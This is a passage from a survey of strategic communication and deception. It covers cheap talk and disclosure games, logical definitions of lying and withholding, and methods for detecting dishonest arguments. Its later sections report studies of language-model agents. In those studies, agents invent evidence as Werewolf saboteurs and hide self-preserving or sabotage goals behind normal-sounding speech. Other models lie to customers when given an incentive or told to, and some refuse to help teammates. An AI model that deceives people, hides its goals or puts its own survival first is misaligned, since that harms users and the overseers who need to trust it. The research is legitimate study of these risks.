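The reasoning models could produce the equilibrium intervals when given a hint, but none used them without it. Misunderstanding does not explain this well, because the models answered correctly in 41 of 45 cases when asked directly which action each side wanted. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the models can be strategically vague but are not inclined to be.

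The evidence for ability is weaker than the first column suggests, since the hint supplies much of the answer. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes overrode the wrong number and stated the equilibrium's actual intervals. GPT-5.5 mostly replied with bare labels such as "Interval 9", so it may have been following instructions without checking whether the intervals could exist. The formula is also standard, so the models had probably seen it in training. As for inclination, using the intervals raised a model's own loss in 29 of 32 comparisons, so a model that understood the receiver would have had good reason not to use them.

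### Evidence that the hearer can check

In cheap talk, P can send any message, regardless of what it knows. When P presents evidence, it can send some messages only if they are true. For example, it cannot show a genuine certificate for a grade that a disk did not earn. It can still withhold a certificate that the disk did earn, but in 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why that may not help it. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) summarises their result as showing that scepticism toward silence forces full revelation.

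Suppose P is selling C a disk whose grade is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. P has a certificate of the grade and can show it for free. C pays a price equal to the grade it expects, and P wants the highest price. If P never showed the certificate, C would expect a grade of 3 and pay 3, so P would get more by showing a 4 or a 5. Once C knows this, it takes silence to mean a 1, 2 or 3 and pays the average, 2, so P gains by showing a 3 as well. Silence then means a 1 or a 2, and C pays 1.5, so P also shows a 2. In the end only a 1 is withheld, and C can infer the grade from P's silence.

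Economists call this *unravelling*. Here concealment breaks down, as truthful reporting did in the cheap-talk game. P always wants a higher price, so its interests conflict with C's at least as sharply as before, but C learns everything.

The argument fails if certificates cost too much. If showing one costs 1.2, P will not show a grade of 2 even when C treats silence as a 1, because 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 is less than 1. P then stays silent with a 1 or a 2, so C pays the average, 1.5, for silence. P still shows a 3, because 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 is more than 1.5. With a cost of 0.4, the unravelling would still have happened. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), which models company managers, proves that full disclosure is possible if and only if practically every manager would be left, after paying the cost, with at least what the worst information would bring.

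It also fails if P might have nothing to show, a case that the economist Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose P has a certificate only half the time and cannot prove that it lacks one. C can no longer treat silence as a sign of grade 1, because silence often comes from a P with an average disk and no certificate. In equilibrium, C pays about 2.57 when P is silent, and P withholds certificates for grades 1 and 2 because C cannot tell whether it has one.

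C must also know what kind of evidence P could have. In the persuasion example, C did not know that P had read the log, so it had no reason to find P's silence about the reboot suspicious. C also cannot treat silence as bad news if it does not know which news would be bad for P.

Even when these conditions hold, hearers may not be sceptical enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the argument on people in a laboratory. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers did not treat silence as negatively as they should have.

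Many real messages fall between cheap talk and proof. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models a speaker that can lie but incurs a penalty for doing so. Speakers with low values inflate their claims, but the hearer can still work out the true value. Speakers with high values make the same claims as one another, so the hearer cannot tell them apart.

Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, studied another mixture, with language models as sender and receiver. The sender describes a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car by 12 or 24 attributes. Half of these can be checked, but the receiver can make only a few checks. The sender is penalized if a check exposes a false claim. The researchers also ran one pairing, Grok-4.1-Fast as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver, under two other sets of rules.

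| Rules | What the sender did | How accurately the receiver judged |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver can check nothing | Invented and exaggerated much more | Least accurately |
| The receiver can check some claims, at a cost | Mixed true claims, false claims and omissions | In between |
| The receiver sees the true value of everything the sender mentions | Invented little, and left out unfavourable attributes | Most accurately |

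When its claims could be checked, the sender was still not candid, but it replaced most of its inventions with omissions, which the receiver handled better. Under complete unravelling, the sender would have gained nothing by omitting information. Exaggeration also did more harm here than in the benchmark by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, where a program could learn a constant offset from many messages with known answers. GPT-5-mini had to judge claims about many attributes without such a record. These comparisons involve only one pair of models, so other pairs may respond differently.

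In the main tournament, models that did well as senders tended to do poorly as receivers. Kimi-K2-Thinking was one of the strongest senders but a weak receiver, and Gemini 3 Flash was the reverse. As a sender, Gemini 3 Flash often left attributes out, which hurt its results because receivers treated the omissions, at least in part, as bad news.

### Messages before a repeated game

An agent can also use cheap talk to influence what another agent will do when neither has private information about the world. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari studied this in four games in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026). Two agents each choose A or B at the same time, for ten rounds, without knowing when the game will end. In half the runs, both first send a short, non-binding sentence, and neither sees the other's sentence before writing its own.

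| Game | Both choose A | Both choose B | One chooses A, the other B | Average payoff per round without and with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 each | 1 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 | 2.34 → 2.74 |
| Snowdrift | 3 each | 0 each | A gets 1, B gets 5 | 2.25 → 2.81 |
| Stag Hunt | 5 each | 1 each | A gets 0, B gets 3 | 3.38 → 4.37 |
| Harmony | 5 each | 0 each | A gets 3, B gets 1 | 3.40 → 4.43 |

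The researchers ran 19,200 pairs of agents using four small models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2) and six background stories, such as business rivalry or friendship. They measured how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. Messages reduced the average rate from 63.8% to 18.9%. Of the 96 combinations of model, game and story, 71 became significantly more stable and five became less stable. Those five all involved stories about friends or colleagues.

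Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen agents and 83.2% of Granite agents switched in every round, whereas an agent choosing at random with fixed odds would switch at most half the time. Qwen and Granite agents did so even in Harmony, where A gives a higher payoff whatever the other agent does. Lorè and colleagues suggest that these models may tend not to repeat the letter they have just written, though they did not test this. With messages, switching fell by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for Granite, but only by 15 for Gemma and 8 for Falcon. Much of the average gain therefore came from reducing a tendency that was weaker in Gemma and Falcon.

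With messages, switching fell by 43.5 points in Harmony and 38.7 in Stag Hunt. The larger drop should have been in Stag Hunt if messages worked mainly by telling each agent what the other intended, because choosing A there is wise only if the other agent will probably do the same, while in Harmony an agent does not need to know. In a follow-up, the researchers recalculated Qwen's choices with different text in place of the latest message. The partner's real message lowered the expected rate of switching by 12.9 points compared with no message, and unrelated sentences such as "The sky is blue" lowered it by 7.4. But when the researchers presented those sentences as the partner's message, switching rose by 8.2 points. Both the content and the apparent source of a message therefore matter for Qwen, but some of the benefit comes from having any text there at all.

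Switching measures only whether an agent repeats its action, so an agent that always chose the worse option would count as perfectly stable. The payoffs show that agents settled more often on A, to their mutual benefit, but the study did not measure honesty. The instructions told agents not to disclose their actions or strategy in their messages, so they had few promises to keep or break. Lorè and colleagues also excluded models trained specifically to reason, and it is still unknown whether such models, or larger ones, would gain as much from messages.

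## Lying, bullshit, withholding and deception

An adviser that reports 0.62 when the true value is 0.50 may be lying, or it may be using a code that its hearer can decode. The difference depends on what the adviser believes and intends, so logicians have defined the kinds of dishonesty in those terms. Related work studies agents that use dishonest arguments against opponents that may detect the dishonesty.

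### Definitions based on belief and intention

*A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) uses a logic with separate symbols for belief, intention and communication. In the table, Bσ means that the speaker believes the sentence σ, Hσ that the hearer believes it, Iσ that the speaker intends it to be true, and Tσ that the speaker tells it to the hearer.

| Act | Formula | In words |
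|---|---|---|
| Lie | Tσ ∧ B¬σ ∧ IHσ | The speaker says what it believes to be false and wants the hearer to believe it |
| Lie with objective φ | Tσ ∧ B¬σ ∧ BH(σ → φ) ∧ IHφ ∧ ¬BHφ | The speaker says what it believes to be false because it expects this to make the hearer believe φ |
| Bullshit | Tσ ∧ ¬Bσ ∧ ¬B¬σ | The speaker says σ without believing either σ or its negation |
| Withholding | ¬Tσ ∧ Bσ ∧ I¬Hσ | The speaker believes σ, does not say it, and wants the hearer not to believe it |
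| Half-truth leading to δ | Tσ ∧ Bσ ∧ IHσ ∧ BH(σ → δ) ∧ ¬BHδ ∧ B¬δ ∧ ¬T¬δ ∧ IHδ | The speaker says something it believes, so that the hearer will infer δ, which the speaker believes to be false |

A lie does not have to be false. If P believes that the disk is sound but says that it is faulty, P has lied even if the disk is faulty. The speaker's intention also matters, because it separates lies from jokes. But a liar does not always expect the hearer to believe the statement. Suppose a crime boss knows that a gang member is an undercover FBI agent and tells the agent that the gang has no informants. The boss can only want the agent to think that the boss believes this. Sakama and colleagues cover this case with a second definition, which replaces IHσ with IHBσ.

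The objective in the second row can have little to do with the lie itself. Someone who tells a telephone salesperson that they have something on the stove may not care whether the salesperson believes it, as long as the call ends.

The term "bullshit" comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who described it as indifference to how things really are. A financial consultant, paid by the hour, is bullshitting when they recommend stocks without knowing whether they are a good investment. A salesperson on commission who praises an unfamiliar product also wants the customer to believe the praise, which makes it *intentional* bullshit. A man tells a half-truth when he tells his girlfriend that he has a permanent job, so that she will expect him to have a stable income, but leaves out that the company is nearly bankrupt.

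Any statement that a speaker wants the hearer to believe is exactly one of sincere, a lie or intentional bullshit. Withholding overlaps with the others. Someone who lies that σ also withholds ¬σ, and someone who tells a half-truth withholds the fact that would block the false inference. The logic has no symbol for a duty to disclose, so the formula for withholding can't be used to tell whether the speaker did anything wrong. The formula applies equally to a seller who hides a defect and to a householder who won't tell a burglar where the valuables are.

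### Two meanings of "deception"

In *Truth, Lies and BS*, Caminada defines deception as giving the hearer carefully selected correct information while hiding the rest, so that the hearer reaches a conclusion the speaker does not hold. For example, someone who wants a friend to visit mentions that the newspaper predicts good weather, but leaves out that its forecasts are unreliable and that the better television forecast predicts rain.

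This works because further information could overturn the friend's conclusion. In classical logic, missing a premise only means that a hearer draws fewer conclusions. But in the server example, a hearer who doesn't know about the reboot accepts an argument it would otherwise reject.

Sakama and colleagues would call the weather report a half-truth. They reserve "deception" for an act that succeeds, so a lie that nobody believes is only attempted deception. Their verbal definition requires the hearer to end up with a false belief, but their formulas require only that the dishonest act causes the belief the speaker wanted. If P lies that the disk is faulty, C believes it, and the disk turns out to be faulty, the formulas count this as deception even though C's belief is true.

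### Five test cases

Caminada also defines lies and bullshit by what the speaker knows instead of what it believes. With K for knowledge, a lie is Tσ ∧ K¬σ and bullshit is Tσ ∧ ¬Kσ ∧ ¬K¬σ. Neither formula includes a term for intention. Both use the logic S5, in which an agent can know only what is true, so some cases are classified differently than under the belief-based definitions.

| Case | Sakama and colleagues | Caminada's formulas |
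|---|---|---|
| P says the disk is faulty and believes it, but the disk is sound | Sincere | Bullshit |
| P says the disk is faulty and believes it is sound, but the disk is faulty | Lie | Bullshit |
| P has no data and confidently says the disk is faulty | Bullshit | Bullshit |
| P says, truly, that the sensor passed last month's test, so that C will trust a sensor P believes to be unsound | Half-truth | Neither, but "deception" in Caminada's sense |
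| P leaves out the reboot so that C will not learn of it | Withholding | Neither, but "deception" if P also presents a selection of other arguments |

The first row is a problem for the knowledge formulas. Nobody can know a falsehood, so an honest mistake counts as bullshit however good the speaker's grounds were. Caminada offers another definition that handles this case better. Under it, an agent bullshits when it has very few of the relevant arguments it could have had. P's mistake then counts as bullshit only if P had looked into the matter far less than it could have.

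The guess in the third row is a clear case because P has no data. If P thought the disk was 60% likely to be faulty, the verdict would depend on how sure an agent must be before it counts as believing something, and none of these formulas contains degrees of belief. P could avoid the problem by saying the disk is probably faulty.

In the last row, the verdict depends on why P left out the reboot. If P did not realise that the reboot mattered, it did not intend to keep C ignorant, so the formula for withholding does not apply. C still lacks a relevant fact that P knows. This is withholding in a wider sense, and it harms C just as much.

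A single message can combine lying, bullshit and withholding. In the earlier persuasion example, P knew that a reboot (r) had made the sensor unreliable, but told C only s (the sensor is sound), s → f and f (the disk is faulty). Suppose P believes a claim when it has an acceptable argument for it. P then believes ¬s, and believes neither f nor ¬f. By the definitions in the first table, s is a lie, f is intentional bullshit, s → f is sincere, and P withholds r. Parsons and colleagues would say that P did not lie, because s is in its knowledge base and they count everything there as a belief. But P's knowledge base contains a contradiction, and the logic of Sakama and colleagues does not allow contradictory beliefs.

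### Applying the definitions to language models

Researchers can record what a language model says, but they can't look up what it believed or intended. They can partly address this problem by controlling what the model is told. If they tell it that the server rebooted and it tells C that the server did not, that is fairly good evidence of a lie, although the model may have overlooked the information.

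Showing why a model left something out is much harder than seeing that it did. A model reporting on a server log might omit a reboot simply to keep its message short. One test is to give the same log to a model that works for the server's owner and to one that works for a disk seller. If only the second regularly leaves out the reboot, the omission depends on what the model stands to gain, which is about as strong as behavioural evidence of intention can be.

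Bullshit is probably the easiest category to apply, because its basic formula does not mention intention. If a model states confidently that the disk is faulty, but gives the opposite answer about half the time when the question is reworded, it has no stable belief about the disk. Caminada's view of knowledge suggests another test. An agent that knows a subject should be able to defend its position against objections, as a climate expert should be able to answer an interviewer. But a language model can write a fluent reply to almost any objection, even if the reply has nothing to do with its original claim.

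The logic also assumes that agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs and always recognise their own lies. A model may have read that the server rebooted and that reboots make the sensor unreliable, yet still say that the sensor is reliable because it never connected the two facts. The logic would classify this oversight as an insincere statement.

### A debate game that a dishonest argument wins

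*Dishonest Arguments in Debate Games* (Sakama, 2012) introduces a game in which players may use false or inaccurate arguments to win. *Debate Games in Logic Programming* (Sakama, 2013) gives a version in which each player's beliefs are a set of facts and rules. A rule can include a condition such as "the sensor is not patched", which holds unless there is an argument that the sensor is patched.

The game works as follows:

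1. One player claims an argument.
2. The other player must answer with an argument that defeats it, either by establishing something that it assumed was not so, or by establishing the opposite of one of its conclusions. (An attack of the second kind fails if the other argument undermines one of the attacker's own assumptions.)
3. Each player adds the rules it hears to a separate store and can use them in later arguments. It also deletes any rule of its own that the new argument undermines, unless it can find an argument that defeats the new one.
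4. The players alternate until one of them cannot answer, and that player loses.

Suppose P knows that there was an alarm, that it sent the sensor a software update, and that the installation failed. P has two rules: an alarm means a faulty disk unless the sensor is unreliable, and an update means the sensor is patched unless the installation failed. C knows that the server rebooted, and has the rule that a reboot makes the sensor unreliable unless the sensor is patched.

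| Turn | Player | Claim | Does the player believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | The disk is faulty, because there was an alarm and nothing shows that the sensor is unreliable | Yes |
| 2 | C | The sensor is unreliable, because the server rebooted and nothing shows that the sensor is patched | Yes |
| 3 | P | The sensor is patched, because it was sent an update and nothing shows that the installation failed | No |

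C knows nothing about the failed installation, so it cannot answer and P wins. C also deletes its rule about reboots, and its facts and rules now imply that the disk is faulty. P had no honest answer to turn 2, so it would have lost without the dishonest argument. In Sakama's own example, a prosecutor who knows that an apartment's light was broken argues that a witness could see the suspect by that light.

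Sakama grades claims by how far they are from the player's beliefs. A *credible* claim follows from them. An *incredible* claim follows on one consistent reading of the player's rules but not on another. For example, P's rules might imply only that either the disk or its controller is at fault, and P blames the disk. An *incorrect* claim follows on no reading but does not contradict the player's beliefs. P's claim in turn 3 is incorrect because P has no rule for concluding that the sensor is *not* patched. If P had such a rule, the claim would be *false*. (A *misleading* claim has a conclusion that the player believes for a different reason. It is useless for winning, since the player could give the real reason instead.) Sakama recommends that players use the most truthful claim available, in the order credible, incredible, incorrect, false.

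Sakama also proves that an honest player wins if its initial beliefs include everything the other player believes and more, and concludes that a better-informed player has no reason to be dishonest. That conclusion holds only when the player is defending something it believes. If a disk seller's agent knows everything C knows, and also knows that the disk is sound, it has to be dishonest to win the argument that the disk is faulty.

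### Catching a speaker in a contradiction

Sakama's 2012 paper also discusses how a player can detect the opponent's dishonest arguments. Arisaka, Hagiwara and Ito (2019), in *Formulating Manipulable Argumentation with Intra-/Inter-Agent Preferences*, describe a detection rule that appears to be Sakama's. Under this rule, a speaker is deceptive if it has presented two arguments as acceptable and a chain of its own arguments leads from one to the other through an odd number of attacks. In the simplest case, one argument attacks the other directly. Chains with an even number of attacks don't count, because they amount to a defence.

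In the debate about the server, C could catch P if P later reported that the installation had failed, because that report would attack P's claim that the sensor was patched. C could not use the rule to catch P if P never mentioned the failure.

Arisaka and colleagues use the party game Mafia to show that the rule can err in both directions. Three players are left: a killer, a detective who knows everyone's role, and a civilian who knows only their own. The killer wins if a player from the other team is voted out, and loses if the other two vote for the killer. The civilian first guesses that the detective is the killer. The detective denies this and accuses the killer, who then claims to be the detective.

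If the civilian now switches to accusing the killer, the rule classifies the civilian as deceptive, although they have only changed their mind in response to new arguments. The rule does not detect the killer, whose public claims are consistent. A careful deceiver that has to contradict itself can even exploit the excuse that protects the civilian, by pretending that its two arguments attack each other, so that either was reasonable at the time.

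To avoid these errors, Arisaka and colleagues compare what a speaker says with what the detector thinks the speaker believes. The detector works out which of the speaker's claims are acceptable given the public arguments, and which are acceptable in its model of the speaker's mind. Both calculations give priority to arguments that the detector knows the speaker knows to be true. If the two results have nothing in common, the speaker is certainly deceptive. The detective knows that the killer knows their own role, and so catches the lie immediately. The civilian has no such knowledge and cannot tell which of the other two is lying.

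Certifying honesty has stricter requirements. The two results must match exactly, and the detector must know that everything the speaker claims is true. Otherwise the speaker could be guessing or holding something back.

### Suspicion and excuses

An agent that suspects a deception might give the speaker a chance to explain. Takahashi and Yokohama, in *On a Formal Treatment of Deception in Argumentative Dialogues*, base a persuasion dialogue on this idea. They call it deception when an agent presents an argument while hiding another that attacks it. Each agent has its own set of arguments and a model of the other agent's arguments, which it updates during the dialogue.

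An argument is *dishonest* if the speaker's own arguments do not support accepting it. It is *suspicious* if the hearer's model of the speaker does not support accepting it. Because that model may be incomplete, an argument can be suspicious without being dishonest, or dishonest without being suspicious. A hearer that finds an argument suspicious can name the argument it thinks the speaker is hiding. The speaker must immediately give an excuse, which is a counterargument to the named argument. Otherwise, the dialogue ends and the speaker counts as dishonest.

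In their example, Alice wants Bob to join her in Professor Charlie's laboratory and tells him that Charlie is generous. Bob replies that Alice knows Charlie is strict and is hiding it, because she also knows that he dislikes strict professors. Alice has several possible excuses:

- She can say that Charlie is strict but can help with Bob's promotion. She believes this and Bob has no answer to it, so it clears her.
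- She can say that Charlie isn't strict, since he gave her an excellent grade for a poor report. She does not accept this argument herself, and Bob has heard that some students failed. If she has no further excuse, she loses.
- If Bob raises the failed students, she may be able to say that this was a rumour and that everyone passed. She knows something that refutes this too, but Bob does not, so two dishonest excuses clear her.

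Takahashi and Yokohama prove that a speaker whose argument was honest always has an honest excuse. Alice's first argument was honest by their definition, because her point about promotion outweighs Charlie's strictness. She could therefore have cleared herself without lying, and she loses in the second case only because she picks the wrong excuse.

A dishonest argument goes undetected if the hearer finds no reason in its model to reject it. Even if the hearer becomes suspicious, the speaker can escape detection if it can answer every objection the hearer can draw from its model, including objections to those replies. The proof assumes that the speaker's arguments and attacks form a tree. The replies can themselves be dishonest, so an agent with a large stock of arguments is harder to catch.

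In the server example, suppose P knows about the reboot and presents the disk argument anyway. If C also knows about the reboot and knows that P has read the log, C can accuse P of hiding it, and P has no excuse. But C's model of P can contain only arguments that C has itself, so the method can expose an attempt to deceive only when the hearer already knows the hidden fact. Takahashi and Yokohama acknowledge that the case without this restriction on C's model still needs study.

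Kokusho and Takahashi, in *Evaluation of Dishonest Argumentation based on an Opponent Model*, used simulations to test whether dishonesty helps. They generated every possible dialogue in each of 200 cases, using trees of fewer than 20 arguments. The table shows the share of cases in which the persuader won at least as many dialogues as it lost. Each row covers 50 cases, and the agent that does not know all the arguments knows about half of them.

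| Who knows all the arguments | Who starts with a model of the other | Both may be dishonest | Only the persuader must be honest | Both may be dishonest, but may pass only when they have no other move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader | Persuader | 36% | 32% | 36% |
| Hearer | Hearer | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Persuader | Hearer | 62% | 60% | 50% |
| Hearer | Persuader | 40% | 40% | 64% |

Allowing the persuader to be dishonest raised the total by only three cases out of 200. The rule about passing mattered more, though it helped the persuader in one row and hurt it in another. Kokusho and Takahashi conclude that dishonesty affects the chance of winning, but they also report finding no significant difference, which fits their numbers better. They also found no relationship between the arguments each agent started with and the result.

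The simulations provide little evidence about skilled deceivers because they count every legal dialogue equally, including those in which the persuader chooses a foolish lie. A real deceiver would choose its moves. In two cases, the persuader could never win if it had to be honest, but sometimes won if it could be dishonest. It won these dialogues by exposing the other agent's dishonesty, which its extra arguments gave it more chances to do. When both agents could be dishonest and pass freely, it won this way in only 2.0% of the dialogues in one case and 7.4% in the other.

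### What a deceiver has to work out

To avoid detection, a deceiver has to reason about what its target knows and what its target thinks the deceiver knows. This ability to reason about other minds is called *theory of mind*. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) applies it to games in which players belong to secret teams. Suppose a red player is considering a move that would look incriminating if made by someone who can see the general. The move will reveal red's team if a blue player knows that red can see the general, but red may avoid detection if blue is unaware of the general.

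The model assumes that honest players update their beliefs by the rules of probability and know which ways of playing each role are possible. It also limits agents to two levels of reasoning about minds (what I think you think I know), because earlier work found that deeper levels bring little benefit.

Sarkadi and colleagues model a deceiver that reasons about another agent's mind under uncertainty. In the server example, suppose P thinks there is a 50% chance that C has not heard of the reboot, in which case hiding it will work. P also thinks there is a 20% chance that C knows about the reboot but not that P has read the log, so C will reject the disk argument without blaming P. In the remaining 30%, C knows both and will expose P. If P values a successful deception at 100 and rejection without blame at 0, hiding the reboot has a positive expected value only if P's loss from exposure would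 be less than 0.5 × 100 / 0.3, or about 167.

An agent caught deceiving others also loses their trust. In Arisaka and colleagues' model, each agent gives every other agent a numerical trust score and updates the score whenever it detects deception or honesty. When two agents' arguments attack each other and the hearer does not know which is true, the hearer sides with the agent it trusts more. Trust from earlier games can therefore lead to the wrong result in the Mafia game. A civilian who remembers the detective as a liar and the killer as honest will probably vote to eliminate the detective.

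Sakama and colleagues suggest that the kind of dishonesty should also affect how far trust falls. They propose that an agent should prefer a half-truth to withholding, withholding to bullshit, and bullshit to a lie, whenever the milder act would achieve its objective. If agents follow this ranking, a hearer that catches an agent in a half-truth can perhaps still trust it not to lie, while an agent that lies would probably do anything milder. But an agent that instead chose a half-truth because it was harder to detect might lie as soon as lying became safe.

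A deceiver can also protect its score by being vague. Instead of claiming to be the detective, the killer in Mafia can suggest that the detective might be bluffing. The killer does not know whether the game has a detective, so the suggestion contradicts nothing the killer knows, and even the detective cannot show that it is deceptive. Arisaka and colleagues point out that this may be the better tactic when the same players will meet again.

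## How language-model agents behave when their goals conflict

In Werewolf, a party game closely related to Mafia, players expect some of the others to lie. Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) used the game in *Even More Deception* to study what happens when one language-model agent also stops playing for its own team. Other researchers give an agent a reason to lie, or instruct it to mislead. These methods produce very different rates of deception, sometimes in the same model.

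### A player with a hidden goal

Werewolf has eight players: two Werewolves and a village team of four Villagers, a Seer and a Doctor. Each night the Werewolves choose a victim, the Seer learns one player's role, and the Doctor protects one player from the Werewolves. Each day the players debate for up to eight turns and then vote in secret on whom to remove. Nobody learns the roles of players who have left. The village wins when both Werewolves are gone, and the Werewolves win when there are as many Werewolves as other players.

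The researchers changed one player's goal but not its role or powers. Under *self-preservation*, the player's goal was only to stay alive, whichever team won. Under *sabotage*, its goal was for its own team to lose. Four models (Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 mini) each played 30 games for every combination of role and goal. The Werewolves could not kill this player on the first night, so it always took part in at least one debate.

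When everyone had their normal goals, the village won about 71% of games. One self-preserving village member lowered this by about 14 percentage points on average, and a saboteur lowered it more. The table lists the models for which the village's win rate changed significantly, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 5% of the time.

| Player with the changed goal | Self-preservation | Sabotage |
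|---|---|---|
| Villager | None | All four |
| Seer | None | All four |
| Doctor | Qwen | All four |
| Werewolf | Gemma, Qwen | GPT-5 mini |

A treacherous Seer was the most harmful, lowering the village's win rate by up to 57 points. It typically reported some genuine findings to gain trust, then invented evidence against innocent players.

The results for self-preservation are harder to interpret. With 16 comparisons, about one should look significant by chance. But a self-preserving Doctor cut the village's win rate to 40% in every model, and the three results that weren't significant came close. The Doctor's effect is therefore probably real, and 30 games were too few to confirm it in each model separately. In the two Werewolf results, the village won less often, so the selfish Werewolf helped its team, as expected, since a Werewolf can survive to the end only if its team wins.

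The changed goals also affected what players disclosed and whom the Doctor protected.

| | Normal goal | Self-preservation | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villager's statements that reveal its role | 13% | 11% | 7% |
| Seer's statements that reveal its role | 36% | 20% | 22% |
| Doctor's statements that reveal its role | 28% | 21% | 26% |
| Doctor protects itself: Qwen | 5.7% | 38.0% | 17.1% |
| Doctor protects itself: Gemma | 15.3% | 70.3% | 59.7% |
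| Doctor protects itself: GPT-5 mini | 9.1% | 23.7% | 16.2% |
| Doctor protects itself: Llama | 13.6% | 33.3% | 21.0% |

The disclosure figures come from a search for set phrases, so they indicate the direction of a change more reliably than its size. Keeping quiet did not significantly help self-preserving players survive. Fauchard and colleagues suggest that silence can look like a Werewolf's evasiveness, while speaking up attracts the real Werewolves. A Doctor that protects itself also leaves the Seer exposed, so the village loses its best source of information.

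### Private reasoning and public speech

Each player wrote out its reasoning privately before making a statement. The researchers converted each piece of reasoning and each statement into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then used a program to group similar lists into clusters. The clusters of private reasoning closely matched the players' goals. The main exception was the Werewolf, whose reasoning under its normal and self-preserving goals overlapped because both require the village to lose. For every role, public statements made under different goals overlapped heavily, and how often a player spoke did not reveal its goal either.

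A player has good reason to keep its private reasoning separate from its public statements. Other players can't see its reasoning, but they read its statements and vote on whether to remove it, so a saboteur that sounds like a loyal Villager keeps its influence. But some of the contrast probably comes from the method. Players often restated their goal when they reasoned (one wrote, "My sole objective is survival"), which would separate the clusters even if their plans were similar. Public speech also differed, since Seers with a changed goal revealed their role much less often, but a comparison of overall meaning can miss such a difference.

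Saboteurs spoke almost normally, but their secret votes were very different from those of loyal players. Even so, the votes that other players cast against them hardly changed. Twice a day, the researchers asked the players whether anyone was secretly pursuing a goal that did not fit their role. More than 90% of the time, players with normal goals said no. They could not see the votes or the reasoning, so they had to judge from speech.

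### Lying on a company's behalf

A false statement in Werewolf may be a lie, a guess or a mistake about the game so far. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) presents KnownLieBench, a test that checks what an agent knows before giving it a reason to lie.

Suppose a shop's policy and a customer's record show that the shop owes the customer a refund to their card. The test then runs as follows:

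1. The model reads the policy and the record and answers a neutral question about whether the customer is entitled to the refund. No customer is present and nothing depends on the answer.
2. If the model answers wrongly, the researchers leave the case out of the deception score.
3. If it answers correctly, it talks to a simulated customer as the shop's agent. The customer can look up the policy.
4. Another model reads the conversation. It counts a lie only if it can quote a false claim by the agent.

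The 112 cases cover eight domains: retail refunds, airline refunds, security deposits, subscriptions, billing disputes, health insurance, vehicle recalls and debt collection. In 64 cases the customer is in the right. In the other 48 the agent should refuse, which tests whether the models can tell a justified refusal from a false one.

Each case has three versions. In the first, the agent has no conflicting incentive, and the 16 models with reported results lied at most 2.1% of the time. In the second, the agent learns that the company would lose by giving the customer what it owes, but nobody tells the agent to lie. In the third, the agent is told to deny the entitlement and give a false explanation. The table shows how often some of the 18 models lied to a customer who began with moderate trust in them.

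| Model | Incentive alone | Instruction to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 37% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 38% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 86% |
| Average of all 18 models | About 25% | About 69% |

MiniMax-M2.7 lied readily when told to, but hardly ever when lying was merely useful. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in about half the cases where it was not told to. The two models would have looked almost the same in a test where they were always told to deceive.

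"Incentive alone" is not quite accurate, though, because in the refund cases the agent's private instructions told it to avoid a card refund by any means available in the conversation. The model itself chose to lie in pursuit of that aim. An honest agent could still have offered store credit while admitting that the customer was entitled to a card refund.

The knowledge check also covers only the entitlement, so an agent that invents a fee or a deadline may have misunderstood something the check didn't test. The researchers therefore recalculated the rates for 15 models, counting only lies in conversations where the agent never disclosed what the company owed. The average fell from 21.9% to 14.7% under the incentive and from 63.3% to 52.1% under instruction, so the gap between the two conditions remained large.

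Models lied almost as often when the customer initially distrusted the agent as when the customer trusted it, but the lies worked more often on trusting customers. Among the 11 models that lied most under the incentive, about 18% of lies succeeded with a distrustful customer and 58% with a trusting one.

Training for honesty had a modest effect. The researchers took Llama-3.1-8B's conversations, kept those in which the customer received what the company owed, and trained the model to imitate them. On new cases with the incentive, its rate of lying fell from 51% to 40%. Two other training methods produced smaller changes that could have been due to chance, as did training a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B.

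### Helping a teammate at one's own cost

An agent can also fail a teammate without saying anything false. If P never checks the log because checking takes time, P has no fact to withhold, but C still does not get the information. Economists call this *moral hazard*, where an agent avoids effort because most of the benefit would go to others, who cannot easily observe whether the agent made the effort.

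*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) presents a game built around this problem. Each agent must choose among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only a teammate can find out which one, and to do so it must pay a fee and give up a reward for its own work. The teammate can then post a warning, and the team succeeds only if every agent makes the right final choice.

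In one experiment, Malenfant controlled the partner's behaviour so that the team succeeded if the tested agent paid to look up the danger and failed if it did not. Team success was worth 1 in total, of which the agent received a share α. Its own work was worth 0.35, and looking up the danger cost k. Looking it up therefore benefits the agent only if

α − k > 0.35.

With a fee of 0.10 and a share of 0.40, for example, the agent gets 0.30 by helping and 0.35 by doing its own work. The team as a whole gets 0.90 if the agent helps and 0.35 if it does not. An agent that maximizes its own payoff will refuse to help, which leaves the team 0.55 worse off.

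Malenfant varied the fee and the share over 3,015 decisions per model. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when helping was slightly worse for it than its own work, and always helped when helping was slightly better. Nemotron-3 Ultra was almost as exact. Claude Opus 4.8 also switched close to the predicted point, but over the whole experiment it helped in 46% of the decisions where helping reduced its payoff. Claude Fable 5 helped in 98% of such decisions.

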